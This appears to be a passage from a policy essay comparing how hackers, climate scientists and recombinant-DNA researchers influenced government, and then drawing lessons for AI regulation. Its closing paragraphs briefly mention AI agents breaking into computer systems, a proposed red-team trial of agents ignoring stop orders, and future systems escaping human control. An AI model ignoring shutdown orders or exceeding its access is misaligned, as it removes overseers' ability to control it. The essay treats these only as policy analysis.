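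The senators couldn't check this claim, but Congress's own auditors gave them reports the same day on poor computer security at the State Department and the aviation regulator. The committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, said that government agencies were "ill-prepared". Even so, *Landmark Senate Hearings Exposed Risks and Threats That Are Still Being Confronted* (Tropeano, 2019) describes the later response by government and industry as often incomplete.

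The hackers had won a respectful hearing from officials who might have preferred to prosecute people like them. The Pentagon first invited outside hackers to attack its own systems 18 years later, in a 2016 trial called "Hack the Pentagon", which paid people for finding flaws. According to the Department of Defense, 1,410 people took part and the first report arrived after 13 minutes. Hackers sent in 1,189 reports, of which 138 described valid flaws that nobody else had reported. The trial cost $150,000, or about $1,090 for each valid flaw, and roughly half the money went to the hackers.

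The department fixed all 138 flaws within about a month of the trial's end. It estimated that an outside contractor might have charged more than $1 million for a similar test, though it had an interest in making the trial look successful. The trial covered only five public websites and no critical networks. That limit probably made it easier to approve, because an official who authorised it risked little more than embarrassment.

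Those small-scale results led to larger programmes. The U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* describes plans for two more, along with a policy on how outsiders could report flaws. By October 2018 the department had completed its sixth public programme, in which hackers found over 150 flaws for the Marine Corps (U.S. Marine Corps' *Hack the Marine Corps Bug Bounty Challenge Results Released* (2018)).

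An alignment researcher could propose a similar trial to a defence department, in which outsiders try to make an AI agent ignore an order to stop. An engineer can usually repair a faulty website and check that the repair works, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for a model that ignores orders. The outsiders might therefore find far more failures than the department could fix.

### Hansen's testimony

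James Hansen, a climate scientist who directed a NASA institute, testified to a Senate committee on 23 June 1988, during a drought and a heatwave. In the hearing record, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (1988), he says the earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, and that he could link the warming to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence". The Associated Press reported that he put the chance of being wrong at 1%. He also said global warming wasn't to blame for the drought, although it would make such droughts more common.

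Hansen was more forceful outside the hearing, where he told reporters that it was time to "stop waffling". Within weeks several members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide, according to Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress*. The magazine's account, published twenty years later, left out the limits of Hansen's careful statement and reported that he had been 99% certain that pollution was already causing droughts and heatwaves.

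At first both US parties took up climate change. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president in 1988, promised to act on the greenhouse effect, and in 1992 he signed the first international climate treaty. The scientific case also grew stronger, and by 1995 the IPCC, whose reports governments help to approve, had found a "discernible human influence" on the climate.

In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about two fifths of Republicans. A bill to limit emissions passed the House in 2009 with only eight Republican votes and never came to a vote in the Senate.

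Hansen kept his job, but the White House budget office changed the text of his testimony in 1989, and in 2006 he accused NASA's press officers of trying to restrict what he said in public.

### Why climate became partisan

Some people blame scientists' advocacy for making climate change a partisan issue. Scientists who warned of danger often supported taxes or regulation, which Republicans tend to dislike. A Democratic senator, Tim Wirth, had organised Hansen's hearing, and Al Gore, a Democratic vice president, later became the best-known climate campaigner. A Republican voter could reasonably have concluded that climate change was a Democratic cause.

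The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, because the parties' supporters still held similar views about ten years after Hansen spoke. In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) found that statements by political leaders and the state of the economy had the largest effects on Americans' concern about climate change between 2002 and 2010, while the publication of scientific information had very little effect. In experiments, advocacy also had mostly small effects on climate scientists' credibility.

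Scientists in Britain campaigned too, but Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister, gave a speech on global warming three months after Hansen's testimony. Only a handful of MPs opposed the Climate Change Act of 2008. This cross-party agreement lasted for many years despite the scientists' advocacy, though it has since weakened, and in 2025 the Conservative leader promised to repeal the act.

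Industry opposition explains more. In 1989 oil, coal and car companies helped form the Global Climate Coalition to resist limits on emissions. In 1995 its own scientific advisers wrote that the basic science of the greenhouse effect could not be denied, but the group kept stressing doubts in public. In 1998 the oil industry's trade association drafted a plan to persuade ordinary Americans that the science was uncertain. The companies had a strong motive because the 1997 Kyoto Protocol would have required rich countries to cut their emissions.

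But industry money alone can't explain why the division followed party lines. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against a treaty like Kyoto, and one of the resolution's two main sponsors was Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia. Opposition based only on jobs and profits should have divided coal states from other states more than it divided Democrats from Republicans.

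Party strategy helps explain the rest. In 2002 the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty on climate change. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who supported a carbon tax, lost his primary heavily in 2010, though he had angered conservatives on other subjects too. Democrats probably also contributed. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) found that Republican voters became more sceptical after Democratic politicians featured more prominently in climate news. The study can't prove causation, but it suggests that campaigners should worry more about which politicians adopt their cause than about whether scientists speak.

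Most likely, people opposed climate policy because the remedies were expensive, and party leaders then made opposing it a test of loyalty. Climate scientists' advocacy probably had a comparatively small effect, which came mostly from Democrats repeating it.

### The three fields compared

Three differences help explain these results. Experts in some fields could demonstrate the problem to a sceptic, and companies sometimes made money from the remedy. The costs also fell on different groups, which matters because a few companies that each stand to lose a lot of money have more reason to lobby than millions of people who each gain a little.

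| Field and remedy | Could experts demonstrate the problem? | Did industry gain from the remedy? | Who bore the costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA: safety guidelines | No, the danger stayed hypothetical | Somewhat, from clear rules | A few laboratories, for a short time |
| Encryption: freer exports | Yes, within hours or days | Yes, from foreign sales | Mainly police and intelligence agencies |
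| Climate: limits on emissions | Partly, with measurements and forecasts over decades | Some firms did, but oil and coal companies lost | Heavily concentrated in fossil fuel companies and regions |

Industry's interests seem to have mattered more than the quality of the evidence. By the 2000s climate scientists had far better evidence of danger than Berg had in 1974, yet they achieved less in Congress than the cryptographers, who had the support of software firms. The 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer fits this pattern. President Reagan's government signed it after DuPont, which was the largest maker of the chemicals responsible and expected to sell substitutes, had accepted international limits.

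Three cases are too few to separate these causes properly. The cryptographers had a clear demonstration and a rich ally at the same time, so nobody can tell whether either alone would have been enough.

AI doesn't match any one of these fields. Researchers can demonstrate that models break into computer systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, but they can't demonstrate that a future system would permanently escape human control. Some remedies are in companies' financial interest, since a developer that protects its models from theft also protects its investment, and evaluators sell their services. A long pause in AI development would be much more like a limit on emissions, because it would cause very large losses for a few companies that can afford to fight it.

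Recombinant DNA is an exception, because scientists won a pause without demonstrating any harm. They could because they ran the experiments themselves, the delay was short, and few of them had anything to sell yet. An employee who signs "Pacing the Frontier" can't stop the employer's next training run. The NIH could also withdraw funding from laboratories that broke the rules. Frontier developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so no public agency has that power over them.
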